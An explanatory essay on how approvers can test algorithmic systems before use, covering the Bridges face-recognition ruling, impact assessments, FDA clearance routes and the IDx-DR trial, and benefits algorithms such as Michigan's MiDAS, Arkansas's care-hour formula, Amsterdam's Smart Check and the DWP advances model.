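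Six months later, the English Court of Appeal ruled on what a public body must find out about software it buys. South Wales Police had been testing live face recognition, in which software compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The cameras scanned Cardiff resident Ed Bridges twice, once at a protest. Bridges sued, lost in 2019 and won on appeal in August 2020.

Part of the case concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their actions might discriminate. The Law Society Gazette reported that the force had breached this duty, before and during its use of the software, by not doing enough to make sure that the software was free of racial or gender bias. The court did not find that the software was biased.

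The lower court found no breach because there was no evidence at the start of the trial that the software might discriminate. This reasoning failed on appeal. In the presentation *Bridges v South Wales Police*, Goulding (2021), a lawyer at Liberty, which represented Bridges, explains that the duty exists to stop public bodies from overlooking such information, so a body cannot comply simply by having no such information. Goulding adds that the force had no access to information from the manufacturer and had done no proper testing.

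In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) treat the case as being about whether the government or the person affected has to test a government algorithm. A strong practical reason to choose the government is that a passer-by has no access to police software. Even a police force with no access to the manufacturer's training data can measure bias. It can put photographs of volunteers of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups on a test list, have the volunteers walk past the cameras, and compare error rates across groups. In the same month as the ruling, the UK Home Office withdrew a visa sorting tool before a court could rule on it.

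### Impact assessments in Canada and the United States

Governments have tried to get agencies to ask such questions earlier by requiring impact assessments. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide to Canada's questionnaire, answers to the risk questions produce a raw impact score, and answers to the mitigation questions produce a separate score. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool reduces the raw impact score by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level, which determines the requirements that apply.

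| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Not required | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Required | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Required | A person must decide | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Required | A person must decide | Treasury Board |

With enough mitigation points, the reduction moves a system with a raw score of 55% from level III to level II, where it no longer needs a human decision or the department head's approval. The department earns those points by answering questions about its own precautions. One question is whether it has a documented process for testing its data for bias. It can answer yes before running any tests, and regardless of what they find.

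Other requirements partly compensate for this. Since a November 2024 revision, departments have had to complete, approve and publish the results, according to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says they must do a new assessment after a significant modification. Peer review brings in someone with relevant expertise, but the department selects the reviewers, according to a Government of Canada guide (2025).

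In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to carry out testing as well as write an assessment. It replaced the separate categories of rights-affecting and safety-affecting systems with a single one, high-impact AI, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Agencies must also monitor these systems after launch and train the people who oversee them. They must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year and disclose their waivers to both OMB and the public, according to the National Law Review.

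After the April deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. Some had, some still had steps to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Others had reclassified some of their uses. The reporting is useful, but it depends on what agencies were willing to tell a journalist, and an auditor would need to see the test results.

The reclassified uses deserve the most attention. An agency that obtains a waiver has to disclose it, so the public can learn which step it skipped. If the agency instead decides that a use is not high-impact, it no longer has to test the system and has no waiver to disclose. Some of these decisions may well be right. To judge one, an outsider would need to know how the agency uses the system's output and how its reasoning changed before the deadline.

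### Whether a completed form is evidence of testing

An institution can complete a legal checklist or impact assessment without properly checking that its system is lawful. The Robodebt proposal went to Cabinet with a checklist that covered legal matters, but the people who filled it in wanted the proposal to pass. South Wales Police had completed a data protection impact assessment, which the Court of Appeal found deficient in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The force had assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to privacy, so it had not properly assessed that risk.

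An approver should therefore ask for the document behind each answer. For legality, this means the legal advice, the instructions it was based on, and written confirmation that the system still works as those instructions described. For accuracy and bias, it means a test report that gives the date, the data source, the number of cases, the error rates for each group, and the name of whoever ran the test. An agency that has done the work can send these documents within a day. If it cannot, the approver should assume that nobody has tested the system.

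Forms can still be worth requiring, especially if the agency has to publish them before launch. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organizations, wrote to the minister in December 2016 explaining why averaging produced wrong debts. By then DHS was sending 20,000 letters a week. If DHS had published an honest description of the calculation in early 2015, the council could have made the same objection before the first debt notice went out.

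## Choosing what medical software is compared with

Once lawyers have confirmed that a system may make a decision, an approver has to find out how well it does so, which depends on what it is compared with. Diagnostic software can do as well as an older product but miss cases that a good specialist would find, and even software that matches the specialist can make no difference to patients' health. In the United States, a device maker's route to market largely determines which comparison it has to make, so a hospital assessing the evidence for a product should first find out which route the maker took.

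### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into classes I, II and III. For a 510(k), the usual route for moderate-risk devices in class II, the maker first chooses a predicate, a device already legally on the US market. It must then show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference raises no new kind of safety question. Software tests and measurements on stored images are often sufficient evidence. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device.

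*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the choice of predicate establishes the new device's class, the special requirements it must meet, and the safety and effectiveness information the FDA needs to judge equivalence. When the right predicate is unclear, the paper recommends that makers consult the agency early.

A new kind of device has no predicate, and the law treats it as high-risk by default. Its maker can request De Novo classification by showing that the risk is low or moderate and that suitable rules would make the device reasonably safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it writes a regulation for that type of device, usually with requirements called "special controls" that every later device of the type must also meet. The first device can then serve as a predicate.

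Premarket approval applies to class III devices, which could cause serious injury or illness. It requires clinical evidence about the device itself, regardless of what other devices are on the market.

IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways* counted the entries on the FDA's list of AI devices on September 5, 2026. The agency warns that the list is not comprehensive.

| Route | Kind of device | What the maker has to show | AI devices listed |
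|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Similar to one already on the market | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | 1,553 |
| De Novo | New, with low or moderate risk | Reasonable safety and effectiveness under general rules and special controls | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness of the device itself, with clinical evidence | 21 |

Speed is one reason for the imbalance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 the median time from submission to decision was 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for a De Novo request. A manufacturer that finds a usable predicate can therefore expect to save about seven months of review, and perhaps the cost of a clinical trial.

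### How a gap in evidence passes from device to device

Once the FDA has cleared a device, another maker can use it as a predicate, and the chain can continue for many generations. Pai (2021) warned in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* that such chains quickly make it hard to tell how a particular device's equivalence was established.

Performance can also decline along a chain of comparisons. Suppose the first device finds 90% of cases in a trial with patients. The second finds 87% on stored images, and a reviewer accepts the difference as small. If the third, fourth and fifth devices each lose another three points, the fifth finds only 78% of cases, although every comparison looked acceptable. And if the first maker never showed that patients do better when doctors use its software, later makers cannot show this for their own software by comparing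 it with the first.

Almarie and colleagues traced the main predicates of 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2024. They found 141 different predicates, 137 of which had themselves been cleared through 510(k). Fifty of the 141 were not on the FDA's AI list, so more than a third apparently contained no AI. Some of the 137 may have been supported by good clinical studies, but a buyer would have to trace back at least one more step to find out.

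Occasionally the predicate has a different use from the new device. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* reviews 24 intensive care products that came through 510(k). Three of them, including one that checks the position of a breathing tube, had predicates for different conditions, body parts or types of image. The accuracy of such a predicate doesn't show how accurate the new device is, so a buyer should look for a test of the new device itself.

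Most of the 24 differed from their predicates in smaller ways, such as an extra source of data or a better algorithm for reconstructing a scan. The main defense of the 510(k) route is that a patient trial for every such change would be slow and expensive, and that the risk is moderate because a clinician usually sees the same image and can overrule the software. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) calls for far more trials but acknowledges that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends.

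The defense is convincing if the change is small and the first device was well tested. A buyer cannot tell from clearance alone whether either is true. The history of IDx-DR, an eye-screening system, shows how much later devices can benefit from a well-tested first device.

### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Early treatment can prevent much of the vision loss, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as they should. IDx-DR, a product of the Iowa company IDx, lets primary care offices screen for the disease. A staff member photographs both retinas, and the software reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy. If it has, the patient should see an eye specialist, and if not, the patient should be retested in a year.

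In April 2018 IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorized in any field of medicine. No clinician interprets the photographs it analyzes. It had no predicate, so IDx used the De Novo route and ran a prospective trial. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial in detail.

IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff founded the company, so the precautions against their influence matter. The researchers settled the endpoints and the statistical analysis beforehand, with advice from the FDA. An outside firm locked the software before the first patient arrived and kept IDx away from the software and the results until the data were final.

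Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no known retinopathy. The practices' own employees, none of whom had photographed an eye before, took the photographs after four hours of training. IDx therefore tested the camera, the training and the staff along with the algorithm, under roughly the conditions a buyer would have.

The researchers compared IDx-DR's answers with a much more thorough examination. At the same visit, a certified photographer used a different camera to take three-dimensional pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the pictures IDx-DR analyzed, and also made a scan that reveals swelling at the retina's center. Three experienced readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin graded the pictures without knowing IDx-DR's results, and the researchers used the majority's grade.

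| | Level the trial had to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The first two columns are easy to confuse. Abràmoff and colleagues report that sensitivity exceeded an 85% endpoint, which is true of the estimate. But under the statistical plan, the trial succeeded if it ruled out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could be somewhat below 85%. An approver who needs at least 85% should ask for the lower end of the interval to exceed that figure, which would have taken a larger trial or a better result.

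In an earlier laboratory test, an almost identical version of the system had a sensitivity of 97%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of about ten points to the more demanding reference examination, the inexperienced photographers and a less selected group of patients. If IDx had submitted only the laboratory result, primary care doctors would have expected the system to miss about 3 in 100 patients with the disease, when it actually missed about 13. Most of the patients it missed had milder disease. The software flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight.

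### Patients and outcomes outside the results

The published sensitivity and specificity cover 819 of the 900 participants. Of the rest, eight did not complete the procedures, 40 had no usable grade from the reading center, and 33 had photographs too poor for IDx-DR to produce a result. Ten of those 33 had the disease.

To test how much the missing grades could matter, the researchers assumed that IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40 ungraded patients. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, still above the 75% the trial had to rule out. If a clinic treated the 33 patients without a result as if they had tested negative, it would miss 10 more cases, and sensitivity would drop from about 87% to 83%. In its warnings for the product, the FDA tells clinics to retest such patients immediately or refer them.

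Nearly half of the 73 patients excluded from the analysis had lenses that were cloudy or could not be graded, compared with about 10% of the patients in the analysis. Black patients were 47% of the excluded group and 28% of the analyzed group. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of those two shares suggests there was one. A clinic with many older or Black patients would have good reason to check how often the system fails to give them a result.

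In the trial, the positive predictive value was 73%, according to the FDA's summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. But partway through, the researchers started recruiting people with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases, and 24% of the analyzed patients had more than mild retinopathy. In a practice where that share is 10%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 51%, so nearly half the referrals would be unnecessary.

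The FDA considered such errors tolerable. A patient with a false alarm gets an eye exam, which guidelines already recommend every year. A patient whose disease the software misses should be tested again, and retinopathy usually progresses slowly. This reasoning depends on patients coming back, but the product was developed because many do not have regular exams.

The trial did not follow patients after the visit, so it could not show how many flagged patients saw a specialist or received treatment, or whether anyone kept sight they would otherwise have lost. It also had no comparison group of practices without the system. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that in ACCESS, a later randomized trial, autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. Completing screening makes early treatment possible but does not itself improve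 eyesight.

IDx-DR also looks for only one disease. The trial included 11 patients with a sign that can indicate glaucoma, and the software did not flag 6 of them. These did not count as errors in the trial, but a patient told that the eye test was fine could easily misunderstand the result. The FDA required a warning that the system does not screen for glaucoma.

### What later eye-screening devices had to show

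By granting the De Novo request, the FDA made IDx-DR available as a predicate for later devices of the same type, as BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* noted. It also attached special controls based largely on what IDx had done. Makers of such software must:

- report sensitivity, specificity and both positive and negative predictive value, with confidence intervals;
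- test performance under the expected conditions of use;
- measure how much results vary between operators and cameras;
- provide training and test whether it works;
- specify which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

To measure variation between operators and cameras, IDx had 24 patients photographed ten times each by three operators on two cameras. For 23 of the patients, the software's result never changed. Approvers in other fields could copy this inexpensive test.

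The FDA cleared a rival product, AEYE-DS, under the new category in November 2022, about six and a half months after receiving the submission, finding it substantially equivalent to its predicate (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*). *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients in all. A 510(k) device can therefore have evidence as strong as its predicate's when the special controls require it.

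IDx's updates show how the size of a change can affect the evidence. In 2021 the FDA cleared a modified IDx-DR without a new clinical trial. According to Innolitics, the maker stated that the modifications did not affect clinical performance and referred to the original results. In 2023 the company ran a new prospective study at eight primary care practices for a successor that uses a cheaper handheld camera and takes one picture of each eye instead of two. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new pictures as having less contrast and covering less of the retina, so the old results could not simply be applied to the successor.

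### What the censuses of AI devices counted

IDx-DR is unusual among AI devices the FDA has authorized. For *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA authorized between September 1995 and July 2023. The FDA had cleared 668 of them (96.7%) through 510(k). Only 368 summaries gave a study design, and 6 of those studies were randomized trials. Among summaries that gave the number of patients or samples, the median was 300. Three summaries reported patient outcomes such as survival.

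Basic accuracy figures were often missing too. About a quarter of the summaries gave a sensitivity, and 6% gave a positive predictive value.

Abulibdeh and colleagues listed 1,357 devices authorized up to December 5, 2025, searched a database of medical papers for studies of patient outcomes, and used software to collect clinical trial numbers from the FDA's web pages. They linked 34 devices to registered trials. For 3 of these, the primary endpoint was something that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function, and for 28 it was accuracy or another indirect measure. Radiology had 1,059 devices but only 3 linked trials.

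The title of their paper, with its "3 actually tested on patient outcomes", claims more than this method can establish. The count would miss a maker's unpublished study or a study that nobody registered, and some FDA pages were not fully accessible. The earlier census by Lin and colleagues covered about half as many devices but found 53 whose summaries mentioned prospective data, which shows how much the method can miss.

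The FDA reviews a confidential submission, but the public sees only a short summary of it, so a study design missing from the summary may still have been in the submission. The censuses are therefore better evidence of what a hospital can find out than of what the FDA knew. A randomized trial would also be excessive for some products, such as software that sharpens an image.

Reviews using different methods have found that prospective evidence is scarce, which is a serious problem for hospitals. In *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues reviewed 1,016 devices and found a reference to prospective validation for fewer than one in five. A hospital can ask the maker for the full study report and should treat a refusal as a reason to run its own test.

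### Two failures that do not show what clearance missed

Abulibdeh and colleagues use two well-known products to illustrate the danger of weak evidence, but neither is a good example of a failure of FDA review. One of them, Epic's sepsis model, had no FDA clearance when it failed at Michigan.

The other is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. The paper describes it as FDA-cleared, but that is doubtful. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the health news outlet STAT published in Scientific American, quotes a researcher as saying that regulators in the United States and South Korea did not require a clinical trial before sale. A law professor told STAT that makers of such systems should have to prove safety and efficacy first. These remarks don't settle whether the FDA cleared Watson, since many cleared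 devices have had no trial either, but they fit better with a product that the FDA never reviewed.

IBM had run no clinical trials of Watson for Oncology. The system's recommendations came from the preferences of doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, and most of the published studies measured how often it agreed with other doctors. Agreement is a weak comparison, because a system can agree with doctors who are wrong or disagree with doctors who follow a different but equally good practice. It can still help a particular hospital decide whether to use a system. A Danish hospital found that Watson agreed with its doctors only about 33% of the time and decided not to buy it. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite that figure as a failure in use, but the hospital measured it before deciding whether to buy.

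The proposed remedy would add two stages of trials to the testing on stored data done before clearance. Makers would run prospective studies with at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, then outcome trials with at least 2,000 afterwards. The order is sensible, but the numbers cannot suit every product. For example, a trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group to detect a fall in deaths from 10% to 8% by conventional statistical standards, while a trial that measures whether patients complete screening may need far fewer.

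### Recalls as a measure of weak evidence

Recalls might show whether weak evidence lets bad products through. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices. Each event was one recall number paired with one device, so a single fault could count several times. Of these events, 79 (43%) happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

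After adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, the researchers found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. They suggested requiring prospective evaluation, or granting clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data.

But the adjustment did not account for whether a product was only software or also included a machine. Many recalls of AI devices have nothing to do with AI. The faults that Lin and colleagues list include a probe handle that could crack and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans.

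Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) included hardware as a factor in their study of 903 devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone. They had also recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the link with clinical evidence became weak once the model adjusted for hardware and other differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around both estimates was much larger than the gap between them.

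So the recall studies offer only modest support for requiring more clinical evidence. They also cannot show that devices without such evidence are safe, because someone has to notice a fault before the maker can recall the product. A cracked handle is obvious, but a missed tumor may look like a radiologist's mistake or bad luck, and no one may ever connect it with the software. Lin and colleagues found adverse event reports for only 36 of their 691 devices, and 458 of the 489 reports concerned malfunctions. Hospitals that want to detect wrong outputs have to compare the software's results with later diagnoses themselves.

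### Approving updates in advance

All this evidence concerns one version of a product, but makers can retrain software every few months. A significant change normally needs a new submission, so a maker may leave a known weakness in place to avoid another review.

The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which it proposed in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. The plan, submitted with the device, lists the changes the maker intends to make, explains how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without asking again. The agency set out its expectations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued a further version in August 2025. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), plans can accompany submissions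 on all three routes, but the maker has to carry out the changes as specified.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan. Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, had received De Novo authorization that included the plan. To release a new version, the maker had to show that it met the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original and was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. The final test could not include any patient whose data had been used in retraining.

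This arrangement keeps performance from slipping with each device in a chain of predicates. In the earlier example, each device was three points worse than the one before, and a fixed target of 85% would have ruled out the third, which was at 84%. But the target protects patients only if the maker keeps refreshing the test data. A maker that tests successive updates on the same patients can end up tuning the software to them, even if it never trains on their records.

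Few makers use these plans so far. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of the 168 summaries for AI devices authorized in 2024, or 17%. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that a later study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues found authorized plans for only 43 of 794 devices from 2023 to 2025, or 5%. The two teams probably counted differently, since 28 of the 43 plans are unlikely to date from 2024 alone. Dabek's team found all four elements it looked for (the list of changes, the test protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users) in 72% of cases.

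A hospital needs to know about updates because its local validation applies only to the version it tested. Among the plans that explained how users would learn of a change, 70% relied on revised labeling or instructions, and only 30% provided for writing to customers directly. A hospital could therefore be running a new version without its staff noticing. To avoid this, the hospital can require in the purchase contract that the maker announce each update in advance and supply the test results, so the hospital has time to test the new version on its own patients' records before switching.

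## Measuring wrongful decisions before benefits are cut

A false alarm in eye screening sends the patient to an unnecessary appointment. If a benefits agency acts on a false flag, the claimant can lose rent money and may also have to pay a penalty. An approver therefore needs to know the system's positive predictive value (the share of flagged claimants who have committed fraud) at the local rate of fraud.

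### Why most flags are false when fraud is rare

Suppose an agency has 10,000 claimants, 1% of whom commit fraud, and a vendor offers a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The system would flag 90 of the 100 claimants who commit fraud and 10% of the 9,900 honest ones, or 990 people. Of the 1,080 flagged claimants, 90 would have committed fraud, a positive predictive value of about 8%. If the agency cut benefits for everyone flagged, 11 honest people would lose them for each person who committed fraud.

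Better sensitivity hardly helps. A system that caught all 100 guilty claimants would still have a positive predictive value of only 9%. Specificity matters far more:

| Specificity | Guilty people flagged | Honest people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 99.9% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The agency rarely knows the true fraud rate, because some fraud goes undetected. To estimate it, experienced investigators would have to examine a random sample of all claims without seeing the system's results. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten frauds, so a precise estimate takes a lot of work. Measuring positive predictive value takes much less, because investigators need to examine only flagged claims, and 100 or 200 of them are enough for a usable estimate.

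### How Michigan's MiDAS found fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which had cost more than $44 million. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that one aim was to eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff. MiDAS followed "logic trees", branching rules that the agency supplied, and used no machine learning.

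*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS determined fraud. When an employer's wage records did not match a claimant's eligibility, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If the claimant did not answer, MiDAS recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also said that any mistake was unintentional. MiDAS could not judge intent, which separates fraud from error. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS demanded the money back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the agency could take claimants' tax refunds and part of their wages.

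This was especially dangerous for people who had stopped claiming benefits. Patti Jo Cahoo last received benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, but she was no longer reading its messages and did not reply. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

Before launch, the agency had help from a consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions. A manager testified that the firm mainly kept the project on schedule and on budget and made sure that MiDAS did what the agency had requested. The court's description of the contractors' work includes no test of whether the fraud findings would be correct. MiDAS could work as requested and still make wrong findings, because the agency had asked for a system that treated a failure to respond as fraud.

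CSG had advised that MiDAS should only recommend decisions for an examiner to review. But the specification the state wrote with CSG's help required the system to decide all types of issue without staff. The agency also adopted CSG's recommendation to spread earnings evenly over a period if nobody supplied better figures, which was the method behind Robodebt. According to a second court opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once run the agency, testified that his advice against the fraud rules was not followed.

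Judges hearing appeals noticed problems within months. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes Robert Kester, a landscaping worker accused of fraud although he had truthfully told the agency that he had quit his job. A judge threw out the finding in April 2014 and blamed a glitch in MiDAS. Another judge found that MiDAS could not read forms that claimants had faxed, because the agency scanned them into a separate system. The agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had lost data when it moved from its old computer.

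The state's Auditor General later found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this is not the error rate for all findings, but it was a good reason to measure that rate.

### What Michigan's review of the findings showed

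The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned the director that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. A first review of computer-made findings, published in December 2016, put the error rate at 93%, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Charette gives the figures from the fuller review:

| How the agency found fraud | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
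| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these make about 44,000 wrong findings, or 70% of the total. *Automated Stategraft*, a case study by Kohl, a lawyer who represented claimants, applies the 93% rate to more than 60,000 findings, but that rate came from the earlier, narrower review. Some people wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have owed money because they had received too much by mistake.

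The agency could have discovered the problem with very little work before launch if examiners had run the rules on closed cases and investigated a random sample of 20 of the resulting fraud findings from scratch. If 85% of findings are wrong, the chance that at least half of such a sample would be right is about 1 in 4,000.

The early results looked like success. The number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold, and in little more than a year the agency's income from fraud findings and fines grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million. An approver who sees an increase this large after a new system is introduced should check for errors before counting the savings.

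The wider review led to $20.8 million in refunds, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan. The Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) also allowed claimants to sue the state for damages. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The agency's supervisors were not held personally liable because the claimants had not shown a violation of any clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

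### Arkansas's formula for care hours

Some benefits decisions are about how much a person needs, unlike a fraud finding, which is either right or wrong. In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services replaced nurses' assessments with an algorithm that set the hours of home care, such as help with bathing and dressing, for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The program served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

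The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, approved the state's program. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says CMS did so on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours of care. An objective tool gives two people with the same answers the same hours, but it can still give both too few. The state had used the underlying questionnaire since 2013, but only to decide who qualified for care, and that experience does not show that the questionnaire can measure how much care someone needs.

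Recipients sued, alleging that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Justia), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the new rule. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide from the recipients' side, the official in charge and senior colleagues testified that they did not understand the 16-page algorithm. Staff who don't understand an algorithm are unlikely to notice a coding mistake in it.

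Legal Aid also complained that the department had released no data on who had gained and who had lost. About 100 people had come to it for help within a year, and most had been receiving 40 hours or more before losing between 20% and 60% of them. People who seek a lawyer are usually those with the biggest losses, so the typical change can't be inferred from these cases. An average from the department would not have shown how many people lost hours or how much they lost. If three-quarters of recipients gained two hours a week and the rest lost six, the average change would be zero.

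The department could have calculated everyone's new hours before changing any of them and sent nurses to visit the people facing the largest cuts. If the nurses found that those people could not manage on the new hours, the state would have known the formula was unsafe before anyone lost hours.

By 2018 the department could not easily go back to relying on nurses' discretion. In May a judge barred it from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule, and a week later had to order it to stop again. But a federal official told the state that it could not return to the earlier method, which CMS considered subjective, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. A legislative panel cleared the department's rule, although the panel's chairman said that this was "not the system we want". Before approving a system, an approver should settle what the agency will use if it has to withdraw it,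 and get any outside permission the replacement needs.

### Amsterdam's live test of Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare algorithm much more thoroughly. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, Smart Check used 15 data points to flag social assistance applications for further investigation, and an employee then checked each one. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the city found ethnic bias in early tests and corrected it. The city also consulted academics, chose a model whose results it could explain, and asked a council of welfare recipients for its opinion, which was sharply critical.

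Before the pilot, Amsterdam examined bias by age, country of birth and nationality, among other characteristics, which was unusual. Rotterdam confirmed that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias (Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

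Amsterdam then piloted Smart Check on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, and the system was no better than the city's caseworkers. The city had said beforehand that it would use the pilot to decide whether the new method was better for residents, and afterwards it abandoned the project.

The bias tests on old records were worth doing, but they could not replace the pilot. Investigation records, like bail records, show outcomes only for the people someone selected. Changing a model to flag fewer people from one group also changes which other people it flags, so correcting for ethnicity can create or expose another bias.

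The approval process worked, although critics can fairly point to the years and money the city spent on a system it never adopted. The city compared Smart Check with the people it was supposed to improve on before using it for every applicant, and dropped the system because of the results. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city also gave reporters several versions of the model and its pilot data, so outsiders could check the decision.

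### Why Britain kept a model that showed disparities

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions has used machine learning since 2021–22 to flag requests that may be fraudulent, and a caseworker reviews each one, UKAuthority reports. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model* assessment.

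An internal analysis by the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in its AI fraud detection system. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the department nevertheless saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". According to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, a parliamentary committee concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and the department promised to publish its analysis of bias.

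The Department for Work and Pensions' *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025) followed in July. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* notes that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals. The department did not treat this difference as decisive. It also weighed the scale of fraud, the safeguards around the model and the delay to claimants when judging whether the model as a whole was a reasonable and proportionate control.

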